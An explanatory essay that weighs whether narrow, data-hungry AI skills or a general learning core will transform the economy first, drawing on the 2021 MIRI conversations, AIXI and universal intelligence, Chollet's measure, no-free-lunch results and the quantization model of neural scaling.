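# Shallow Narrow Learning and General Algorithmic Cores: Which Will Transform the Economy First?

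## The question and where it came from

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn skills from examples or practice instead of following steps a programmer wrote. Some researchers think the field advances by accumulating skills, each of which takes a large amount of data. Others think there is a compact general algorithm, a *general core*, that would let one system master almost any new subject without being rebuilt or retrained, and that somebody may find it suddenly. Both camps could be partly right. The question is then whether systems without a core will transform the economy first, or whether someone will find the core while AI is still a modest part of the economy.

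The question took roughly this form in late 2021, in a series of chatroom conversations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the breadth of human ability. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He argued with three people who doubted parts of his view: Richard Ngo, who worked on AI governance; Paul Christiano, who worked on AI safety; and Ajeya Cotra, who forecast AI progress for a foundation. Yudkowsky and Christiano's conversation began on 14 September, and MIRI published the transcript on 22 November (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). A second transcript, by Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky (2021), followed three days later. Rob Bensinger edited and posted the whole series, *2021 MIRI Conversations*.

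Ngo wanted to know how strongly the "shallow pattern-memorisation" abilities of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, supported Christiano's view that AI progress is gradual over Yudkowsky's view that the decisive step is abrupt. Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed this and related questions for several hours. Yudkowsky conceded that GPT-3 was some evidence for the gradual view, because Dario Amodei, who had helped lead the work on it, had made something like an advance prediction. But he was not convinced that the same design would match a human if it had 300 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network, of which GPT-3 had 175 billion) and 10 trillion training samples.

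Ngo and Yudkowsky's disagreement became clearer when they compared GPT-3 with a person at the tenth percentile of intelligence. Ngo proposed giving such a person an economics textbook for a month, then asking both the person and GPT-3 the same questions about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky thought this a poor match, since GPT-3 had not learned its answers from textbooks. He thought a fairer test would have the person read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and practise writing more of them. He said GPT-3 had a real advantage in breadth, but that this did not amount to much without the person's depth. He gave the example of arithmetic, where many people at the tenth percentile could, for good pay, learn to multiply six-digit numbers by a written method and would then easily beat GPT-3.

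Ngo also argued that AI's effects on the world should have few sharp thresholds, because at every stage people do whatever the machines cannot. Yudkowsky had a similar idea in his own model but drew the opposite conclusion. He thought firms would build businesses from mostly human labour plus the one thing an AI could do, take the profit and stop there, so world output would hardly change until some system could bypass the human economy altogether. Nate Soares, who was moderating and was then the head of MIRI, identified the crux as "how useful will the 'shallow' stuff get before dangerous things happen". Later that day he raised the prior question of whether "deep generality" is a good concept.

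Yudkowsky had already put the question in economic terms in his reply to Christiano. He wrote in Yudkowsky and Christiano that, for the gradual picture to hold, AI developers would have to come across "noncore things that generalize widely enough to have this much economic impact" before the core. This version is easier to study than Soares's because people don't first have to agree on what counts as dangerous.

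### How present systems learn

Developers build a system like GPT-3 by *pretraining*. They take a large body of text, cut it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and have a neural network predict each token from the ones before it. If the network gives the correct next token a probability p, its error is −log p, which is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After hundreds of billions of tokens, the network predicts well enough to write essays, translate and answer questions, although nobody trained it for each task separately.

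Newer systems go through further training, an important part of which is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model makes many attempts at a problem whose answer a program can check, such as a mathematics exercise with a known result or code with tests. Attempts that pass earn a reward, and training makes the choices in those attempts more probable. Developers have to supply the problems and the checker, but not worked solutions, so the method applies most directly to mathematics and software.

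*Generalization* is performing well on cases that differ from the training cases. *Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Sample efficiency can improve a great deal inside one domain. For example, in a later conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky cited a claim that a system called EfficientZero had learned Atari video games from 100,000 frames. A general core would have to show both properties together, in subjects its makers had not picked beforehand.

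### Narrow and general, shallow and deep

People who argue about "narrow" and "general" AI often run two distinctions together. The first concerns coverage. A narrow system is competent only in the kinds of task for which its makers trained or adapted it. That can be a long list, and a system with a long list may still lack a core. The second distinction concerns the procedure that the system has learned or uses. Shallow learning produces many data-hungry patterns, each reliable only near the training cases; a deep procedure goes on working far away from them, as the written method of multiplication works for numbers that nobody has multiplied before. (The number of layers in a network, which engineers also call its depth, is a different matter.)

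| | Domains | Procedure | What is in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One | Search through legal moves, which works in any position | Whether such a search counts as deep |
| GPT-3 | Many, all in text | Largely shallow patterns | Whether it lacks a component or only needs more of the same |
| Frontier model of 2026 | Text, code, mathematics, images, use of computers | Unsettled | How much of its skill is shallow |
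| Person | Open-ended, including subjects no ancestor met | Deep in at least some subjects | Whether one algorithm or many evolved skills explain this |

One scale is not enough to compare the chess engine with GPT-3, because the engine applies a compact procedure to a single subject, while GPT-3 covers many subjects with, on the usual account, no compact procedure behind them. Yudkowsky described GPT-3 and MuZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, as having a "weirdly shallow kind of generality", better than chimpanzees across many games or many kinds of text but less intelligent than chimpanzees overall. He also treated depth as a matter of degree. He thought that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was thinking more deeply than Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but less deeply than people had expected Go to require.

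Current frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems available, are the most important to classify. There is little doubt that they are broad, but it is harder to tell how they solve problems. When such a model solves an unfamiliar problem, it may have learned a method that works far beyond its training, or it may have learned so many patterns that few problems are far from all of them, and a correct answer alone does not show which. Yudkowsky worried about a version of this in 2021, when he imagined a system that did real science by thinking ten thousand shallow thoughts a minute instead of one deep thought an hour. He could not rule it out, but said it would surprise him.

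### Four hypotheses about a core

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety implications of brain-like AI, makes the sharpest distinction between large language models and a general core of intelligence. *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has discovered and that these models lack. Byrnes expects that no amount of further training will give it to them, and he cites the human cortex as proof that a suitable learning algorithm exists. His test is whether an AI can found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. People have built companies of that size, but he judged existing AI to be nowhere near doing so.

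Byrnes clarifies his claim by contrasting three views of *adaptation work*, the engineering, data collection and integration needed to make AI useful for one more task. Economists who regard AI as a normal technology expect people to do this work for each new application. Researchers who expect language models to reach AGI think that AIs will eventually do it. Byrnes thinks that nobody will need to do it, because a single AI design will figure out for itself how to do industrial design or control an unfamiliar robot, as a human newcomer does. If he is right, improving language models is not progress towards the core, even if it makes a lot of money.

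In 2021, Yudkowsky believed that a deep core existed, but he was less definite than people sometimes remember about whether present methods would reach it. He thought that scaling up GPT-3 in the most direct way would leave it "lacking a deep core". In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, he expected a successor to need a change that let it do a different kind of thing, a bigger step than the one from GPT-1 to GPT-3. But he allowed that some odd trick he would not have picked out in advance might supply that change within the same line of systems. He also thought shallow learning could add up to something deep, and suspected that a system able to do real science would have got there that way.

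Christiano did not feel that GPT-3 lacked a "core of generality", and expected its successors to "gracefully glide" up to human level. He said GPT-3 clearly did not understand what was going on, but that more layers, perhaps with a change in the training objective, would fix this. (Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is arguably such a change.) Cotra mostly agreed, but thought a system able to improve itself explosively would "probably" have a different architecture from GPT-3. She summarised his view as saying that the big algorithmic ideas arrive early, while the systems are still poor, and that the remaining progress comes from a long period of scaling and routine adjustment. Christiano called this summary vaguely right.

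These last two positions are harder to tell apart than their slogans suggest. Christiano listed possible changes to the design of language models, and Yudkowsky sorted them into large and small. Christiano observed that changes Yudkowsky counted as large were already arriving more than once a year, so another one could not decide between the positions. He suggested looking at the gains from each change instead. Engineers can fit a *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or training compute. New designs that only keep systems on the existing curve, or cut the computing power needed by a factor of ten or a hundred, would favour the glide, while a design that scaled radically better would favour a missing core. This seems the right sort of test, although it would miss a core that first appeared in a small system nobody was comparing with the curve.

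The remaining hypothesis is that there is no core to find. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that intelligence is an assortment of mechanisms suited to different problems, rather than a single power that solves any problem. The views of the economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler only partly fit this hypothesis. Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008, and according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he expected an AI revolution like the industrial one, in which many people improve many technologies over decades. But he expected the first such AIs to be uploaded human brains, which would have whatever generality people have. Drexler has described advanced AI as a growing collection of specialised services, but his claim is about what people will find useful to build and leaves open whether a general core is possible.

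General experience of technology cannot settle which hypothesis is true. In a further conversation among Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, Bensinger pointed out that it is "just a fact about the physical world" whether a reachable algorithm can reason about science as well as people do without vast computing power. Most innovations have small effects, which may make such an algorithm less likely but does not rule it out.

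### Why the order of events matters

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having modest effects on the world to far exceeding human ability. Christiano calls it slow if world output doubles within a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. According to Astral Codex Ten, world output now doubles about every 25 years, so even a slow takeoff means much faster growth, about 19 per cent a year. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

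Which kind of AI transforms the economy first is a separate question from how quickly AI goes from subhuman to superhuman. Cotra noted that Yudkowsky thought this transition could take anywhere from two hours to a couple of years, and that Christiano also expected roughly a couple of years. She suggested that much of their disagreement was about how much effect earlier systems would have had by then.

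How much warning people get depends on whether weaker systems change the economy before the core arrives. If they do, governments and companies see the change coming, and researchers can test systems slightly below human level and learn from their mistakes. If the core comes first, the safety work has to be ready beforehand, with little chance of trial and error. Astral Codex Ten quotes a commenter, Raemon, who finds the gradual scenario more frightening because partial upheavals would keep overturning people's plans.

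The order also affects who controls the technology. Gradual progress leaves several companies and governments competing, while a sudden discovery could give the discoverer sole control. But Byrnes guesses that training a brain-like system would take only about one consumer graphics card, so tens of thousands of actors around the world could build one once the method was known. Rules that rely on monitoring a few giant data centres suit ever larger language models, but he expects them to help only marginally with brain-like systems.

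Whether the economic effects come first depends partly on how large they have to be. One possible threshold, a very demanding one, is the four-year doubling of world output. Another could be the share of the economy that goes into hardware and software, including manufacturing and research. Christiano expected that share to reach 10 to 20 per cent by the time AI took over improving AI. The world could pass the second threshold without passing the first. Yudkowsky gave little weight to total world output, but said that a rise of only 10 per cent in it would interest him much more if it came from a quadrupling of the production of computing power.

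## What a general learning algorithm would be, and how simple it could be

The dispute over a core is partly about whether a compact algorithm could learn almost anything. Mathematicians showed long before GPT-3 that, with unlimited computation, a fully general learner exists and can be described in a paragraph. It is much harder to say how short a learner can be if it also has to run on a real computer.

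### A learner with unlimited computing power

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff worked out a method, *Solomonoff induction*, for predicting the next symbol in a sequence of 0s and 1s. The learner starts with every program in a fixed programming language that might be producing the sequence. It gives each program a starting weight of 2^−L, where L is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the weight. Whenever a symbol arrives, the learner discards the programs that would have produced the other one. To predict the next symbol, it compares the total weight of the remaining programs that would produce a 1 with the total weight of those that would produce a 0.

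Suppose the learner has received 01 six times in a row. One surviving program repeats 01 forever, and another outputs 01 six times and then 1s forever. If the first takes 20 bits and the second 30, the first has 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of the second. If these were the only two programs, the learner would assign odds of about a thousand to one that the next bit is 0. If the next bit were 1, that would rule out the first program and leave all the weight on the second.

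The weights are a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates it with the intelligence-test question "What follows 2, 4, 6, 8?" The rule 2k, where k is a number's position in the sequence, gives 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58, but nobody would accept 58 as the better answer. Solomonoff's method quickly learns to predict any sequence that a program could generate, and any random sequence whose probabilities a program could calculate.

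Marcus Hutter extended the method from predicting to acting. An agent sends an action to its environment, which returns an observation and a numerical reward. Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, considers every environment that a program can describe. It gives each environment μ a starting weight of 2^−K(μ), where K(μ), the *Kolmogorov complexity*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. As AIXI interacts with its environment, it shifts weight towards the environments that make the history so far probable. It works through all possible futures in all these environments and picks the action with the highest expected reward. It doesn't need to be told which environment it is in, whether a chess game or a factory. According to Legg and Hutter, AIXI converges to the best possible performance in any environment where a general agent can do so.

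Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate K. To be sure that a program is the shortest one for something, one would have to know what every shorter program does. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can identify them. A program that has produced nothing after a year might still produce the right output the next day. A computer can therefore find shorter and shorter descriptions, but it has no general way to confirm that it has reached the shortest. The same problem prevents exact calculation of Solomonoff's predictions. Planning would also take too much computation. With four possible actions and four possible responses, one turn has 16 outcomes and twenty turns have about 10^24, and AIXI would have to evaluate these outcomes for every environment.

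Similarly, a program that plays perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end is short, but no computer could finish running it. AIXI's brevity also depends on ignoring the computation needed to run it, so AIXI is only weak evidence for the kind of core that Byrnes or Yudkowsky has in mind.

### Measuring generality

AIXI does at least suggest a way of scoring other agents. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Hutter define the *universal intelligence* of an agent π as

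Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every computable environment μ whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the reward that the agent can expect to collect there. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

A toy version with three environments shows how the sum behaves. In the first, one of two buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the agent gets a reward only if it alternates between the buttons. The third is chess. The complexities below are invented and far too small to be realistic.

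| Environment | K | Weight | Chess engine | Simple learner | Broad learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One button pays | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Alternate the buttons | 5 | 1/32 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Chess | 10 | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.001** | **0.128** | **0.138** |

The chess engine plays perfect chess but has the lowest score, by a factor of more than a hundred. Legg and Hutter intend this result. They argue that Deep Blue would score very low because it cannot exploit trivial regularities outside chess. It would score below even an agent that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation.

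The same arithmetic makes the score a poor guide to economic effects. Mastering chess as well would raise the broad learner's total by only 0.0007. Most paid work takes far more bits to describe than chess, so a system could do the work of a million bookkeepers and gain almost nothing. Legg and Hutter wonder whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, since so much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

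The weights also depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages, but a ten-bit change is enough to alter an environment's weight by a factor of about a thousand. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decision makers across a wide range of environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these particular weights. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that a computer can calculate the measure only in the limit, so turning it into a practical test is not straightforward.

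Legg and Hutter's measure depends only on behaviour, which is its main weakness for identifying a general core. They accept that an absurdly large table of stored answers could earn a high score, because they want to know how well a machine works rather than how it works. Distinguishing a deep procedure from a vast collection of shallow patterns requires something else.

### Skill and the ability to gain skill

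*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) comes closer to that distinction. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a known task, either by building in knowledge of the task, as the makers of Deep Blue did, or by supplying enough training data. His extreme case is a table that stores past situations with good responses and treats each new situation like the nearest stored one. With unlimited data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be useless for anything else.

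He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill. Leaving out some averaging, each task contributes

value × skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

The value is how much the evaluator cares about the task. *Priors* are the share of the information in a good solution that the learner had at the start. *Experience* is the relevant new information the learner receives in training, added up step by step, so a lesson that a slow learner needs ten times counts ten times. *Generalization difficulty* is the share of the solution that is missing from the initial learner and the shortest program that performs perfectly on the training cases, taken together. It is zero if that program also works on the test cases.

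Suppose two learners take up an unfamiliar card game, and for both the value is 1, the difficulty is 0.5 and the priors are 0.2. Learner A plays a hundred hands, gains 0.8 of experience and reaches a skill of 0.90, so its score is 0.90 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8), or 0.45. Learner B plays a hundred thousand hands but takes in little from each, so its experience adds up to 10.8. It reaches a skill of 0.99 and scores 0.99 × 0.5 ÷ (0.2 + 10.8), or 0.045. B is the better player, but by Chollet's definition A is ten times as intelligent. If the rules changed and both played another hundred hands, A would probably win.

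Chollet separates the learning system from the *skill program* it produces. In his view, a frozen chess network is a skill program, and any intelligence lies in the process that created it. He also warns against relying on simplicity alone. Suppose the points −0.75 and 0.15 on a line are labeled "false" and "true". The very short program "true if greater than zero" fits both points but mislabels the next one, −0.1, which is "true". A longer program that stores the points and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly. The example is a bigger problem for a learner that keeps only the shortest program than for Solomonoff's, which keeps every program that fits.

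This definition, which Chollet did not claim was the only valid one, also has drawbacks. Its terms are defined using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly, and the evaluator has to choose which tasks to count. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, though it allows that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC, Chollet's set of abstract puzzles based on the definition, may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

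Chollet did claim that Legg and Hutter were pursuing the wrong goal. If human intelligence were one version of a universal algorithm, AI research would be a search for that algorithm, and copying the brain might be the quickest way to find it. Chollet thinks human intelligence is more like physical fitness, which helps on mountains and basketball courts but not on the surface of Venus. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route, people did worse than one of the simplest possible rules.

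This is a strong argument against a universal core, but it matters less to the economic question, because a learner that covered the human range of subjects would transform the economy even if it were very bad at four-dimensional puzzles. Chollet accepts that engineers may gradually build such a system, and that nothing obvious would prevent them from going beyond the human level.

### No free lunch

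Formal results also limit how general a learner can be. The best known are the *no-free-lunch theorems* that David Wolpert and others proved in the 1990s. In one version, every learner has the same average accuracy on unseen examples, 50 per cent, across all possible ways of sorting things into two classes. Of the ways that fit the labels a learner has already seen, exactly half label the next item "yes" and half label it "no", so if all are equally likely, no method of guessing does better than chance. A second version implies that every learner has some task on which it does badly while another learner does perfectly.

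Critics have used these theorems to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter replied that the standard theorems do not apply to their measure, because it gives simpler environments more weight instead of treating all environments as equally likely. That is correct, but it leaves open whether the real world favours simplicity in the same way.

*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) presents evidence that real datasets are highly compressible. Almost all the datasets that the no free lunch theorem averages over are incompressible noise, since fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be compressed by 20 bits or more. The team used trained networks to compress the labels of image collections and ordinary tables, and saved enough bits to reject the idea that the labels were random.

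They then looked for the same bias in the learners. They turned tables of data, such as records of airline delays, into images and trained small vision networks on them. The networks did well, even though neighbouring pixels in these images have no spatial relation. They also generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and found that the probability GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as its formula got longer. The bias was stronger in larger versions of GPT-3. Even untrained GPT-2 networks with random parameters produced simple sequences more often than chance would.

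This is good evidence that a single learning method can serve many subjects, and the no-free-lunch theorems are a poor argument against a core. It is weaker evidence for a core, because the vision networks still had to train on each table separately, and a general core would have to master a new domain without that. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers, the network design behind GPT-3, do a bounded amount of computation on each input, so they can't carry out many simple algorithms that would generalize well. On some problems with a recursive structure, they instead learn shortcuts that fail on new cases. Writing out intermediate steps lets a model do more computation, but only as much as fits in its context, the limited amount of text it can take in at once.

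### Why a powerful predictor cannot be very short

Some limits remain even for simple problems. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Legg asked whether a computable prediction method could be as elegant as Solomonoff's. He considered programs that read the bits of a sequence so far and guess the next one, with unlimited time, memory and data. Such a predictor *learns* a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

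Legg proved that a predictor which can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of at least about n. For any predictor p, we can build a sequence that p always gets wrong by running p at every step and recording the opposite of its guess, such as 1 when p guesses 0. The program that writes this sequence consists of p plus a few fixed instructions, so the sequence is at most slightly more complex than p. If p can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, this one must have a complexity above n, so p's complexity must be at least about n. Legg also showed how to build a predictor that learns all these sequences and is only slightly more complex than n, so the bound is nearly exact.

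The theorem rules out a short program that can learn every simple sequence, where "simple" includes sequences much more complex than the program. Letting the program acquire complexity from data doesn't avoid this result, because Legg's predictors already have unlimited data. No amount of experience helps p learn the sequence that contradicts its predictions.

The reply does work for many other sequences. A short program can learn to continue any repeating pattern, even if the repeated block is a billion random bits, because it can copy the block from earlier in the sequence. More broadly, Legg proved that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence whose nth symbol takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. The sequences that require a complex predictor are therefore practically impossible to compute, and it is hard to see why a business or laboratory would ever need to predict one.

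Legg's short predictor is too slow to use in practice. After n symbols, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each. At the fiftieth symbol, that is about 5 × 10^30 steps in total. Requiring the predictor to be fast brings back the original problem in another form, because Legg's argument also works for measures of complexity that count running time. Any fast predictor fails on some sequence that takes only slightly more computation to produce than the predictor takes to run.

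So every practical learner fails on some sequences, but the ones in the proof are built to make it fail. The theorem does not settle whether a short, fast learner could handle the problems people care about with little data. Legg thought that progress would require restricting both the sequences and the predictors, and asking how quickly a predictor learns, which makes the mathematics much harder.

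He also concluded that, beyond a certain level of complexity, nobody can prove that a particular predictor can learn all sequences up to that level, even though such predictors exist. He put the threshold at around 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of ordinary text, for reasonable choices of mathematical system and programming language. Developers of very general predictors would then have to rely on experiment, as the field mostly has.

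### Is there a "wonder algorithm"?

Steven Pinker thinks the search for a general learning algorithm is misconceived. In *Steven Pinker and I debate AI scaling!* (Aaronson, 2022), he suggested that intelligence is something like the ability to use information to attain a goal in an environment. The goal has to come from outside, and the same strategy can be clever under one set of rules and stupid under another. He concluded that there are as many intelligences as goals and environments, and that the future holds no "wonder algorithm", "just better and better gadgets". He also wrote that no logician had ever set out a model of what general intelligence would consist of.

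AIXI is a fairly direct counterexample to that last remark. Its goal comes from outside, as Pinker requires, and it uses the same rule to choose actions in every computable environment. But Pinker wanted a mechanism, and AIXI isn't one because nobody can run it. His argument would be stronger if he had said that no *feasible* general method is known.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works mainly on quantum computing, admitted that he had no principled definition of general intelligence. He instead gave the example of an AI that responds as Albert Einstein would but thinks a thousand times faster. If the mind is a computation, a simulation of Einstein's brain would do this, and given the physics of 1904 it would find special relativity within hours. Together with similar simulations of other scientists and artists, it would soon be the leading intellectual force on earth. Aaronson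 thought that whether anybody could build this was a question for engineers rather than philosophers.

Pinker objected that Einstein's brilliance did not extend to world politics, and that the number of possible theories grows exponentially with their complexity, so searching them a thousand times faster makes little difference. He added that experiments would take just as long as before. Aaronson answered that the simulated Einstein would have Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through the possible theories, as well as the extra speed. Aaronson seems right about the search, but his answer does not address the time experiments take, which would slow the economic effects of any core that depended on new data from the physical world.

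In the sequel, *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker compared superintelligence to Superman's powers, which anybody can describe but which correspond to no single physiology. Aaronson replied by imagining a nineteenth-century sceptic who hears about a machine for playing music, keeping a calendar, ordering food and doing difficult calculations, and asks why one device should do all of them. The sceptic would be wrong to call the idea incoherent, even though each task was indeed hard.

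The comparison supports both sides. A computer has the kind of compact general mechanism that Pinker's argument would lead one to doubt. But programmers had to write separate software for the music, the calendar and the food, and a general core would make that adaptation work unnecessary. Aaronson's Einstein makes human generality in a machine look possible, but a simulation of billions of neurons is not a short algorithm, and the simulated brain might be the assortment of mechanisms that Pinker describes.

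### What "core" can mean in practice

People who say that a core exists may mean either of two things, and Chollet's separation of learner and skill program helps to tell them apart. One is a short learning rule, a procedure that starts with little knowledge and gains skill quickly in whatever subject it meets. Byrnes means this when he points to the cortex. Shortness alone is not the difficulty, because Goldblum and colleagues cite a nearly state-of-the-art vision model whose code fits into 280 characters. Networks like it still need large numbers of examples. The undiscovered part, if there is one, would be a rule that needs far fewer. (The size of the human genome limits how complex such a rule can be in people.)

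The other possibility is a learned reasoning procedure. Ordinary training, which needs a lot of data, might produce a network that contains a general method for forming, checking and revising hypotheses. The network could then apply this method to a new subject without changing its parameters. Yudkowsky allowed for something like this when he suspected that shallow learning could add up to something deep, and it would also fit Christiano's expectation of a smooth rise. The learning rule could stay as inefficient as it is now, since developers would need the large amount of data only once. In Chollet's terms, the trained network would be a skill program that had itself become a learning system, and its priors would include everything relevant it had learned in training.

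A system can also combine the two by using an efficient learning rule to learn good methods of reasoning, then using those methods to choose what to learn next. People seem to do this when they learn how to study.

What would count as finding a core depends on whether the core is a learning rule or a learned procedure. To test a learning rule, researchers would start a system with little knowledge and measure how much experience it needs in each of many subjects. A small team could do this on small problems and might succeed before the system knew anything of commercial value. A learned procedure would more likely emerge during an expensive training run, inside a model that already had customers.

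## How training on data adds narrow skills

A language model's average error falls smoothly as developers add data and parameters. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network could produce this smooth curve by learning thousands of separate skills, each rather suddenly, even though the curve looks like the growth of a single ability.

### A smooth curve from separate skills

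Michaud and colleagues call these skills *quanta*. A quantum might be a fact, a rule of punctuation or a small algorithm, and a network either has it or lacks it. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. The probability that a randomly chosen example depends on the kth most common quantum follows a power law, proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. In the simplest version of the model, each example depends on at most one quantum, and lacking it always adds the same amount of error.

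A network that has the n most common skills makes avoidable errors only on examples that require other skills. The combined frequency of those other skills is roughly proportional to n^−α, and so is the network's *excess error*, the amount by which its error exceeds that of a network with every skill.

Suppose also that a network must see some fixed number of examples of a skill before it learns it. Among D training examples, skill k turns up about D × p(k) times, where p(k) is its frequency. The rarest skill the network learns is the one that just reaches the threshold. Since p(n) falls as n^−(α+1), the amount of data has to grow as n^(α+1). With α = 0.5, and everything except the number of skills measured relative to the first row, this gives:

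| Skills learned | Frequency of the rarest one | Training data | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,000 | 1/8 | 8 | 1/2 |
| 16,000 | 1/64 | 64 | 1/4 |

Cutting the excess error to a quarter takes 16 times as many skills, because 16^0.5 is 4. It takes 64 times as much data, because 16^1.5 is 64. If every skill occupies the same number of parameters, the network also has to be 16 times as large.

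Real language models improve much more slowly than this. In Pythia, a family of openly available models, the error fell with an exponent of about 0.083 as the models grew. If that trend continued, halving the error would take a model about 4,000 times as large.

Under the model, developers may also have reason not to wait for ordinary text to teach a skill. Many of the skills a business would pay for, such as closing the monthly accounts in a particular program, are rare in ordinary text, so a developer who wants one soon has to supply examples of it deliberately.

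### How well the model fits

Michaud and colleagues first tried the theory on an artificial task. The network receives a string of 0s and 1s. One of 500 control bits is on, and it determines which three of another 100 bits matter. The network has to answer whether those three contain an odd or even number of 1s. The team made some of the 500 subtasks much more common than others, with α = 0.4.

Error on each subtask stayed flat for a while and then dropped, usually earlier for the more common subtasks. The average error over all 500 subtasks fell smoothly. The number of subtasks learned grew with the amount of data roughly as the theory predicted, but the prediction for training time was less accurate. The theory gave an exponent of 0.29, while the measured exponent was 0.45, because the networks needed less extra time to learn the rarer subtasks than the theory assumes.

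*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) offers an explanation for why a network would learn skills separately even though they share the same parameters. When some skills are much more common than others, the parameters that help with the common ones change much faster, so the network has largely learned one skill before it makes progress on the next.

The evidence from language is weaker. Michaud and colleagues compared the errors of Pythia models with 19 million to 6.4 billion parameters on about 10 million tokens. For some tokens, the error dropped suddenly at one model size, but more often it fell gradually over several sizes. They interpret the gradual declines as a sign that predicting those tokens draws on many skills. This may be correct, but it also allows the theory to fit almost any curve.

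They then looked for the quanta directly. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted confidently and correctly, and grouped those for which training would adjust the parameters in similar ways. Many groups were recognisable skills, such as continuing a numbered sequence. The theory implied that group size should fall with rank with a slope of −1.08. They measured −1.24, but put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. When they tried the method on the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4, it gave about −1.1. The match is therefore encouraging but weak evidence for the theory.

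Researchers could test the theory by training many copies of each model from different random starting points. If the average error on the "sudden" tokens fell gradually, the jumps would have been noise, which would count clearly against the theory. The theory would also fail if larger networks replaced the methods of smaller ones instead of adding to them.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory predicts well how error falls with model size but usually underestimates how quickly it falls with training steps. A rival "Domino" model, in which skills are learned one after another, predicts the same exponent for both, which seems closer to published results. With one common family of training methods, the Domino model implies that learning 16 times as many skills takes 16 times as many steps, rather than 64.

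Neither model limits how general a single skill can be. An algorithm for adding numbers of any length would count as one quantum, and perhaps a method for reasoning about unfamiliar subjects would too. Evidence for quanta is therefore not evidence against a core. If a network acquired a core, its error should fall on many kinds of example at once, and the error curve should bend below the earlier trend. Christiano proposed much the same test, which is to check whether a new design scales radically better.

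### When a narrow skill needs broad training

If skills were independent, a developer could train a small network on one skill and ignore the others. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) found a case where this fails by changing the artificial task so that one skill builds on others. Each of four simple subtasks is to determine whether the number of 1s among four particular bits, out of 64, is odd or even. A composite subtask is to determine the same for all sixteen of those bits.

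None of 40 networks trained on the composite subtask alone learned it within two billion examples. With the simple subtasks added to the training data, 27 out of 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples.

This is probably because the network computes the four simple answers in its first layer and combines them in its second. There are about 635,000 ways to choose four bits from 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose sixteen, so the intermediate steps make the problem far easier. Networks with only one hidden layer, which cannot combine earlier answers, succeeded less often (19 out of 40) and took much longer.

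The three authors call the task fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars do not need to train on a broad collection of text. Broad training seems to matter when a skill depends on simpler skills that its own examples do not teach. This partly supports the idea that general models are good at specialised work because of their breadth. That could be true even if the models have no core, since the broad data may only supply the missing steps.

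A developer can also start with a broad network and cut it down. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark trained networks on two unrelated composite skills and tried to keep only one by removing the neurons that mattered least for it. This quickly damaged the skill they wanted, although brief retraining restored it. The unwanted skill often partly survived. They removed it more reliably by first retraining the network on the wanted skill with a penalty that pushed whole groups of parameters towards zero.

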